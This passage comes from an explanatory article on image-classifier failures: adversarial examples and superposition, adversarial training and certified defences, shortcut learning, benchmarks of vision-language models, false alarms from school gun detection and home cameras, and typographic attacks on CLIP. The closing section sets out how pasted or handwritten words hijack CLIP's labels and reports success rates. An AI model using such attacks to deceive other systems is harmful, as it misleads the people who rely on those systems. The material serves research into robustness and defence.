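| Strengths of fur, wheels, feathers | Fur reading | Wheels reading | Feathers reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When only fur is present, a ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero and the answer is correct. An attacker who adds a little of the other two features lowers the fur reading to 0.6. The readings for those two features are still below zero, so neither addition shows up in the output.

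With more features, the attacker can combine much smaller additions. If 1,000 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, raising each by 0.02 adds 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 to the target's reading. The linear explanation uses the same kind of sum, but over pixels instead of features inside the network. Ordinary pictures rarely activate so many overlapping features in the same direction at once.

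Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer four lines of evidence that this happens. One is theoretical. Superposition would explain why adversarial changes look like noise, since they alter many unrelated features at once. It would also explain why making a network more resistant lowers its accuracy, since a network with less overlap can represent fewer features. It fits the relabelling experiment too, because the noise would contain small amounts of real features. However, this fit is limited evidence because the explanation was devised after these facts were known.

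Gorton and Lewis's second line of evidence comes from toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each is rarely active. They trained 30 networks, with the share of active features ranging from 10% to 100%, and attacked them with changes 10% as long as the average input. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip where they stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

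Gorton and Lewis then reversed the test for their third line of evidence. They made the same toy networks more resistant by training them on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs, and found that the resistant networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the resistant one.

The fourth line of evidence comes from ResNet18, a real image classifier. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's output from a small number of features. The autoencoder's errors should grow when the layer packs in more features. Gorton and Lewis found smaller errors for versions of ResNet18 trained to resist larger attacks, which suggests less superposition.

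In the network's last stage, a repeated-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. A single-step attack raised it only to 128, although it did activate more features in the earliest layers. Gorton and Lewis could not vary the amount of superposition in ResNet18 to test how its resistance changed, so they can't say how much of the vulnerability in real networks superposition causes.

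Stevinson and colleagues tested whether superposition alone can make a network vulnerable. In their artificial task, each label has its own input values, and the correct label is the one whose values have the largest total, so they could work out the correct answer after any change to the input. When the hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were labels, attacks succeeded, and the changes closely matched those calculated from the overlaps. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for six labels in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 labels in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random changes. When the layer had one dimension for each label, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

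They could also control how often an attack made for one network fooled another. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the label scores of networks trained on CIFAR-10. They checked whether an attack's side effects on uninvolved labels followed the overlaps. For example, they tested whether making a network read a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" as predicted. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but such networks labelled only 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, one per label, the correlation fell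 to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. The mechanism may still matter in networks without a narrow layer. Training these with strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made them use fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects superposition to fragile patterns. He used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, but made 30 of the 100 features strong, to represent robust features, and 70 faint, to represent non-robust ones. Networks trained on attacked inputs dropped exactly the 70 faint features. Ordinary networks kept all 100 in the two settings where features were rarest. On this account, training against attacks reduces superposition because it leaves fewer features to store.

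The design of Elimadi's experiment partly determines its result. He multiplied the strong features by 6 and the faint ones by 0.2, so an attack of a given size overwhelms the faint ones far more easily. He also chose the four settings from a range in which attack-trained networks were already known to drop more features. His networks reconstruct numbers and don't label pictures. It is still unknown whether the fragile patterns found by Ilyas and colleagues are the features that overlap most in real classifiers.

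### Do the same changes affect people?

If the fragile patterns are properties of the pictures, people might also respond to them slightly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They showed altered pictures to people for a fraction of a second, and the changes influenced which labels people chose.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of a picture side by side and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. This effect is much weaker than the one on classifiers. Someone who finds one of two almost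 identical pictures slightly more catlike can still see that neither shows a cat.

People can also anticipate some of the machines' mistakes. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants guessed which label a computer would give each adversarial image. They did well above chance for most images. This is evidence that people can perceive some of what misleads a model, although it doesn't show that the images misled the participants.

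A model that resists attacks does not necessarily sort pictures the way people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues this using ImageNet models trained to withstand changes of up to 4/255.

### Training on attacked pictures

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training procedure. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small even after the worst permitted change to each picture:

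minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over d of L(θ, x + d, y) ], with −ε ≤ dᵢ ≤ ε

The attacker, as in the previous section, looks for changes to the picture that maximize the loss, and the trainer looks for weights that minimize that maximum. For each batch of pictures, the training program runs several steps of projected gradient descent using the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. It has to compute new attacks for each batch because the changes that raise the loss most with the old weights may not raise it with the new ones. With seven attack steps, each training step takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

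In the cat and dog example, the attack makes the 10,000 faint patterns misleading during training, so the model learns to rely on the ears instead. Its accuracy under attack rises from 0.1% to 90%, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures (clean accuracy) falls from 99.9% to 90%. This trade-off isn't inevitable for every set of pictures. Ilyas and colleagues constructed a case in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly resistant, but ordinary training doesn't produce such a classifier.

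*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean pictures by comparing each of 186 published models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Adversarially trained models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels and only 500 training pictures for each, the gap was 17.5 points. Many of the CIFAR comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. Without those comparisons, the CIFAR-100 gap shrank to 14.0 points and the CIFAR-10 gap hardly changed.

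### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences looked successful because they broke the attacker's gradient calculation, but the harmful changes still existed. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives it. Values of 118 and 119 both become 112, so a tiny change has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. The fast gradient sign method therefore changes nothing, and the model appears safe when tested with it. But if the attacker raises the value from 118 to 121, it rounds to 128, so a change of 3 steps in the image becomes a change of 16 steps in what the network receives.

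Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how to get round such defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). For a step like rounding, the attacker runs the real defence to get the output, but computes the gradient as if the step had left its input unchanged. For a defence that resizes or shifts pictures at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" covers nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two, one of them by Mądry and colleagues, used adversarial training.

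This history changed how researchers test defences. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking of models tested with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. Its maintainers generally accept only models that have usable gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation loop when labelling a picture. They also lower a model's robustness score if someone finds a better attack on it.

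The CIFAR-10 ranking contains several defences that failed. Four models correctly label between 89% and 94% of unaltered pictures, but at most 1.35% under attack. Another, which keeps only the strongest responses in each layer, scored 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% after attackers tried more starting points. One model lost first place after a tailored attack cut its score from 75.28% to 73.10%.

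### Robust accuracy today

Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a model still labels correctly when an attacker can change each one by up to a stated limit. The table shows RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet alongside clean accuracy. The limit for ImageNet is half the limit for CIFAR-10, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

| Pictures and limit | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
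|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Highest-ranked model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Model by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Highest-ranked model (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |

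Defences on CIFAR-10 have improved greatly, but the best model still mislabels about a quarter of attacked pictures, even when the changes are small enough that people can easily recognise them. It also needed 300 million synthetic training images, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000.

On ImageNet, the resistant ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy 12.5 points lower than the ordinary ResNet-50. The highest-ranked model, Swin-L, has a better clean accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50, but it is also a larger and newer design, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of resistance. Bunzel gives 91.0% as the best clean accuracy of any ordinary ImageNet model, compared with an average of 77.9% for the ten most resistant ones.

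The ranked ImageNet models date from 2024 or earlier, and the top entry may not be the highest published result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports that a very large model adversarially trained on a web-scale image collection substantially beat the previous records.

### Defences with a guarantee

Testing a model with attacks gives only an upper estimate of its robust accuracy, because a better attack may lower the figure. Certified defences instead prove that no change within a given limit can alter the label the model gives a particular picture.

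One way to prove that a network resists every attack within a set limit is to calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each number in the network can take when every pixel varies within that limit. If the lowest possible score for the right label is higher than the highest possible score for any other, no attack within the limit can succeed. The ranges widen quickly in large networks, so the method works best on small ones trained for the purpose. A five-layer network on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Actual attacks cut its accuracy to 32.64%, so the proven figure is at most 0.4 percentage points too low, but its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%.

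Randomised smoothing works with large networks too. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, asks the classifier for a label, and repeats this many times. The final answer is the most common label. If that label has probability p_A under the noise and no other label has a probability above p_B, the answer can't change for any alteration shorter than

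R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The guarantee holds because a small alteration only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around a picture, so most noisy copies of the altered picture could equally have come from the original. At worst, an alteration of length r lowers the top label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which reaches 0.5 in the example when r = 0.64. The proof uses only the probabilities of the classifier's answers, so the classifier can be any network.

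The program can't compute those probabilities exactly, so it estimates them from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture to certify it, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. Classifying that many copies is far too slow for labelling large photo collections. A larger σ can extend the guarantee, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures because the added noise makes pictures harder to classify.

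On ImageNet, they certified correct labels for 49% of pictures against any alteration shorter than 0.5. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values on the 0–1 scale, so the 49% is not comparable with the 59.68% in the table. Changing all 150,528 values by 4/255 gives a length of about 6.1. An alteration of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by only a third of 1/255. The attacks on commercial models in the previous section used 16/255, far outside this guarantee.

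### Changes outside the limit

Adversarial training and certificates both depend on the limit chosen in advance. A printed patch, a misleading texture or a written word can change some pixels by their full range, so the figures above don't cover them.

Resistance to tiny deliberate changes also doesn't guarantee resistance to bad weather. In a demonstration, Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to pictures. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained models labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly.

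Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average on CIFAR-10 across a wider set of simulated problems, including blur, noise and compression. One resistant model scores 82.8% on these, compared with 73.5% for an ordinary one. But on the corresponding ImageNet test, a resistant model scored 36.1%, compared with 39.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Anyone choosing a resistant model for ordinary photographs would therefore need to test it on the kinds of damage those photographs have.

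## Which ordinary objects and textures fool image classifiers?

Image classifiers also mislabel photographs that nobody has altered. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trace many failures of deep learning to one problem they call shortcut learning. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right label in the training pictures but isn't part of what the label means. It can be the background, a surface texture or the pixels along the border.

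Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 of them on grass, and 1,000 photographs of camels, 950 of them on sand. A model that uses only the colour of the ground labels 95% of these correctly. If the outline of the animal is harder to learn and gives the right label only 90% of the time, training will favour the ground. Test pictures from the same source have the same mix of backgrounds, so the model scores about 95% on those too. The problem shows up only in pictures from elsewhere, when the model labels every cow on a beach "camel".

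*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a cancer detector that was highly accurate on test pictures but relied on whether a ruler was in the photograph. The rulers were there because dermatologists already suspected cancer. A person can easily see a ruler, unlike the faint patterns that adversarial attacks exploit.

### Texture and shape

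Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) rely more on an object's surface or its shape. They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as animal skin or rows of bottles, all of which the four tested networks labelled correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine these into 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues. One had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant", and none of its top three labels, which together accounted for 99.9%, was a cat.

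People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them there was no right answer. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
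| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Many answers matched neither, because a substantial share of the combined pictures were hard to recognise for both people and networks.

ImageNet may encourage this behaviour. A network that could only combine evidence from patches 9 pixels wide still had the right ImageNet label among its top five for 70.0% of pictures. Such a network can't detect the outline of a whole animal, so small patches must contain a lot of information about the labels.

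To remove that information, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The patch network's score fell to 10.0% when they trained and tested it on the repainted pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape in 81% of the conflict pictures, up from 22%. The network's design was the same, so the training pictures must have caused the difference. The retrained network labelled 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76.1% for the usual version. Training on both sets, then briefly on ordinary pictures alone, raised this to 76.7%.

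Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion and make three criticisms of the experiment:

- The "texture" also contained colour and pieces of shape, such as parts of outlines.
- Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so there was much more of it for a network to pick up.
- People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

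Burgert and colleagues removed cues one at a time, rather than making them compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 pictures in 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up parts such as a wheel or a head. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges. To remove colour, they converted the pictures to grey. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

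| | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Each figure is the share of original accuracy that a model or the group of people kept. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy from the 6-by-6 shuffle than from the smoothing, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. Better training greatly reduced this reliance, and CLIP's results were closest to people's.

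The treatments were not equally strong, however. By the team's measures, the 6-by-6 shuffle left 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing left 52% of the texture. A filter that removed more texture might have lowered accuracy further. A ResNet-50 had also labelled most of the pictures with high confidence. Some modern training methods resemble the shuffling, which could help the models that used them.

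The two experiments also measure different things, since a model may follow texture when it conflicts with shape, yet do well without texture when the shape is intact. Both results fit a network that depends more than people do on small pieces of a picture and less on how the pieces fit together, though one account calls those pieces texture and the other calls them shape. Under either account, a small region that resembles part of another object can be enough to change the label, which matters more for predicting misreadings than the choice of term.

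The cue that classifiers rely on most also varies with the kind of picture. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same network design on other kinds of pictures, satellite and aerial classifiers relied heavily on texture, and many medical ones on colour. Researchers are still trying to make networks rely more on shape, as in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026).

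### Confident labels from a few pixels

Carter and colleagues tested how little of a picture a classifier needs. They blanked out the pixel whose removal lowered the model's confidence least, then repeated this until only a small set remained. On CIFAR-10, they kept 5% of each picture, or about 51 of its 1,024 pixels. The result looks like scattered coloured dots to a person.

A ResNet-18 correctly labelled 95.2% of the full test pictures and 94.8% of the pictures reduced to dots, with slightly higher average confidence on the dots. Four people who tried to label 100 of the dot pictures got 19.2% right. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% of full pictures right. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for when a model confidently labels a picture based on a region where people see nothing meaningful.

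The ResNet-18 scored high partly because the method chose the pixels that kept that particular network confident. Another ResNet-18, trained on the same pictures from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the same dot images correctly. Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks on only the dots. These scored 95.0% on test pictures reduced in the same way. Carter and colleagues take this as proof that the dots contain real statistical patterns shared across the whole dataset.

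In that test, the original network also chose which pixels to keep in the test pictures, so their positions may reveal its answer to the new networks. Choosing pixels at random avoids this problem, and networks trained and tested on a random 5% of pixels still scored 51.3%, five times the rate for guessing. CIFAR-10 labels are evidently easy to predict from very few pixels, though perhaps not as easy as the 95.0% score suggests.

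On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of a picture to give its label at least 90% confidence. The pixels that sufficed were often outside the object:

- For a pizza, they were concentrated on the shape of the plate and on the table.
- For a giant panda, they included bamboo.
- For a traffic light and a street sign, they were in the sky.

Carter and colleagues show that the plate and table are enough for a network to label a picture "pizza", but not that the network ignores the pizza when the whole picture is available. They suggest that a network that relies on the plate and table could do badly with other round things on tables. Across 1,000 pictures, the pixels that were enough for the label clustered along the borders, although the labelled object is usually near the centre.

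When a network overinterprets, labeling a picture confidently from very few pixels, it also seems more likely to be wrong. CIFAR-10 networks tended to need fewer pixels for a confident label on the pictures they got wrong than on those they got right.

An adversarially trained network had the same fault. Averaging the scores of several networks helped somewhat, since each relies on different pixels. Blanking out a random 20% of the pixels in every picture, during both training and use, also helped somewhat. This lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary pictures but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on pictures with added blur, noise and similar damage. Carter and colleagues expect that better training pictures will be needed to remove the problem.

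### Natural adversarial examples

To find whole photographs that cause errors, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected pictures from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They discarded any picture that either of two ResNet-50 networks labelled correctly, or for which either network gave the correct label a probability above 15%. From the rest, they hand-picked clear pictures of a single object. For dragonflies, the automatic filter left 8,925 of 81,413 photographs. Limiting how often any one confusion could appear reduced these to 1,452, from which the team chose 80. The finished test, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 pictures and 200 labels, which are different enough that confusing two of them is a serious error, such as calling a Persian cat a candle.

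| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained with repainted pictures | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about ten times as many pictures | 11.4% |
| ResNet-152 with Res2Net blocks | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a design without convolutions | 28.2% |
| People (estimate) | about 90% |

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately kept pictures that ResNet-50 gets wrong, so the score of 2.2% doesn't show how often classifiers mislabel everyday photographs. Ordinary classifiers usually label at least 90% of normal ImageNet pictures from the same 200 classes correctly. The selected pictures also fooled networks that weren't used to choose them, including some with very different designs. Networks trained on similar pictures apparently learn similar shortcuts.

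Training with repainted pictures had made ResNet-50 follow shape far more often in the conflict experiment, but it added only 0.13 points here. Either reliance on texture doesn't explain most of these errors, or the repainting corrects it only in artificial pictures. Changing the network's design helped much more.

Hendrycks and colleagues viewed tens of thousands of candidate pictures and described the confusions that kept recurring, but they didn't count how often each one occurred.

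| What the picture contains | Label it tends to produce |
|---|---|
| Wood | Nail |
| Snow | Shovel |
| A hummingbird feeder | Hummingbird |
| A dumpster | Garbage truck |
| Branches covered in leaves | White-headed capuchin monkey |
| Thin lines radiating from a point | Harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders) |
| A digital clock | Keyboard or calculator |

Most of these are objects that often appear together in photographs, like the cow and the grass. In the lines and clock examples, though, the picture only contains something that resembles part of the labelled object. Text detectors can similarly mistake patterns that resemble writing for text. Colour can also mislead a classifier. One network labelled a picture "banana" with high confidence, but gave the right label once the researchers changed the colours. Labels could also vary from picture to picture, as when classifiers labelled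 a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in different pictures.

### Current models on easy questions

Those scores are for classifiers from 2021 or earlier. Researchers test current vision-language models by asking them questions about pictures instead of asking for one label from a list, so the results are not directly comparable. The newer tests do show whether models still fail on things that people find easy.

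In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, some with pictures and some with text only. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly.

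On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Small error rates add up, so if each answer has a 97% chance of being right and the errors are independent, four answers will all be right only 89% of the time. All five models could solve every group when allowed several attempts, so their main weakness was inconsistency.

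Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. This percentage should be interpreted cautiously because of how Kelly and colleagues selected the questions. They used failures shared on social media to define categories of skill, then wrote new questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five models (GPT-5.5 and two each from Google and Anthropic) failed it at least once in four tries in May or June 2026. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a failure would seem absurd, a requirement called "Shock Value".

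The 73% is therefore the visual share of errors on a set of questions built around known weaknesses, not an error rate for pictures. With twice as many picture questions, that share would probably rise even if the models stayed the same. It also doesn't show what fraction of mistakes in everyday use are visual, and a miscounted mug doesn't show whether a model used a shortcut. The models are also changing quickly. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the questions over six months.

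Models do much worse on other tests. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 17 tasks, with five questions each, that require scanning a picture repeatedly, for example to count separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Both models have since had successors. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 short questions that people can easily answer, also found consistent weaknesses in models' visual perception. Scores range from 97% on one easy test to 11% on another largely because the tasks differ, so a model that scores well on simple questions may still do badly on a different kind of picture.

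### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police handcuffed and searched a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after software flagged his empty crisp packet as a possible gun. He told The Baltimore Banner that he had finished his Doritos and put the bag in his pocket a few minutes before officers arrived and pointed their guns at him.

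The software came from Omnilert. According to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*, the district had used it since 2023 to analyse footage from more than 7,000 cameras. At that scale, even one false alarm per camera per year would give staff about 19 a day to handle.

For this reason, a person is supposed to check each alert before anyone calls the police, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student*. The check worked, but the principal reported the alert without knowing that safety staff had cancelled it. Particle News' *Baltimore County orders retraining after AI gun alert misreads Doritos*, an aggregator's summary, gives a timeline from district records. The software flagged the packet at 7:04 p.m., staff cancelled the alert by 7:06, the principal reported it at 7:17, and police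 arrived at around 7:23.

Less is known about why the software made the error. An Omnilert spokesperson attributed it to unusual lighting, the colouring on the bag and the way the student was holding it. This is plausible because all three can change the features that a network computes, but Omnilert declined to release the image, so outsiders can't check the explanation. Changing one thing at a time could settle it, for example by showing the software the same bag in daylight or a plain bag held the same way. The network may have learned a shortcut, such as associating a certain grip with guns, but this is only a guess.

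Omnilert expressed regret, but the company and the school district both maintained that the system had worked as designed. That is defensible, since the detector flags possible weapons for people to review, but it also means the design allows such errors. In Baltimore County Public Schools' *Commitment to School Safety* (2025), the district and the police said they had reviewed their responses and would take further steps with staff. The district promised annual retraining and clearer rules for alerts outside school hours. These measures address how people respond to false alarms but don't change how often they occur.

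### Brake lights reported as a fire

Some home security cameras now send their owners written descriptions of what they record. To Vima's *Security cameras are failing spectacularly at common sense*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from May 2026, reports that a Wyze camera in Houston sent its owner an alert that the neighbour's house was on fire. The video showed the red brake lights of the neighbour's car in the dark. The owner said the false fire alerts kept recurring, and that a long, funnel-shaped reflection in her window had also triggered a tornado warning.

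Other cameras made similar errors. A Ring camera on Long Island misidentified a raccoon as a bear. A Blink camera in Florida labeled its owner a brown bear while she was sweeping in brown clothes. The same camera identified her niece's reflection in a glass door as a person at the door.

The video in the Houston case shows which object the software misread, but not which of its features led to the word "fire". If a red glow at night is common in training pictures of fires, the software may have used it as a shortcut, like the grass under the cow. The software may also have lost detail in the dark, or a language model may have added likely details that weren't in the video. Wyze hasn't said what caused the error. David Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, told the newspaper that such systems recognise patterns extremely well but have no common sense, which is consistent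 with the errors but doesn't identify their cause.

Wyze's co-founder Dave Crosby replied that the descriptions are usually accurate and improve with user feedback, but there are billions of situations for the models to learn. A spokesman for Ring, the Amazon company, who also answered for Blink, said that descriptions may occasionally be imprecise and that Ring uses customer input to refine its model. Neither company gave an error rate. Wyze has more than 13 million users, and there are over 100 million active Ring and Blink devices, though Ring didn't disclose how many customers use the AI descriptions. With so many cameras, a handful of striking mistakes could occur whether the error rate is very low or fairly high.

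## How do written words in a picture change its label?

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) put handwritten labels on household objects to test how reading affects CLIP's answers. CLIP often answered with the written word instead of the object. In the best-known case, they attached a note reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP labelled it an iPod. In an accompanying post, *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI called these "typographic attacks" and pointed out that they need only pen and paper. An attacker doesn't need the model's weights or any gradient calculation, but the attack works only on models that have learned to read.

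Written words can change a picture's label partly because many neurons in CLIP's later layers (the individual numbers those layers compute) respond to a subject in any form. One neuron has a high value for photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". When a word and an object raise the same neuron, the later steps have little information to distinguish them.

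To measure the effect, Goh and colleagues pasted text at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Before they added the text, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features labelled 74.2% of the pictures correctly.

| Pasted text | Intended wrong label | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
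| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

An arbitrary word would probably be less effective at changing the label, because the team picked its words by looking for neurons sensitive to particular text and by searching the ImageNet labels for short names that worked. The effect also depends on the script. Goh and colleagues found no word in a non-Latin script that CLIP connected with its meaning, although CLIP could recognise scripts such as Arabic and Chinese.

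### How a word shifts the scores

A written word moves the picture's embedding towards the embeddings of captions that contain the word, and usually away from those of other captions. The table uses invented similarities for a photograph of an apple, before and after someone sticks a note reading "iPod" on it. As in the earlier example, the similarities are multiplied by 100 before softmax.

| Caption | Similarity, no note | Probability, no note | Similarity, with note | Probability, with note |
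|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of an apple | 0.28 | 0.993 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| A photo of an orange | 0.23 | 0.007 | 0.21 | less than 0.001 |
| A photo of an iPod | 0.20 | less than 0.001 | 0.29 | 0.982 |

The apple caption loses only 0.03 in similarity and fits the picture far better than the orange caption does. The embedding therefore still contains evidence of an apple, even though the iPod caption gets nearly all the probability.

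None of the three captions describes the scene accurately. Suppose the user adds a fourth, "an apple with a note that reads iPod", with a similarity of 0.32. That caption gets a probability of about 0.95, and the iPod caption drops to 0.05. People who experimented with CLIP in 2021 found that more careful captions greatly reduced these errors. But someone sorting a large photo collection can't write a caption for every note that might appear.

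### Why caption matching teaches a model to read

CLIP learned to read because reading lowers its training loss. In each training step, the model must match every picture with its own caption among 32,768. Suppose that 100 of the pictures are book covers and each caption repeats the book's title. A model that reads the title might give the right caption a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.1, while one that recognises only "a book" can give it at most about 1 in 100, for a loss of 4.6.

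In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how often captions repeat words visible in their pictures. They ran a text reader on LAION-2B, a collection of nearly 2 billion captioned web pictures that researchers use to train open versions of CLIP. It found text in 54.6% of the pictures, and 15% of all caption words also appeared in the caption's own picture. The share rose to 30% when they counted near matches, since the text reader misspells some words.

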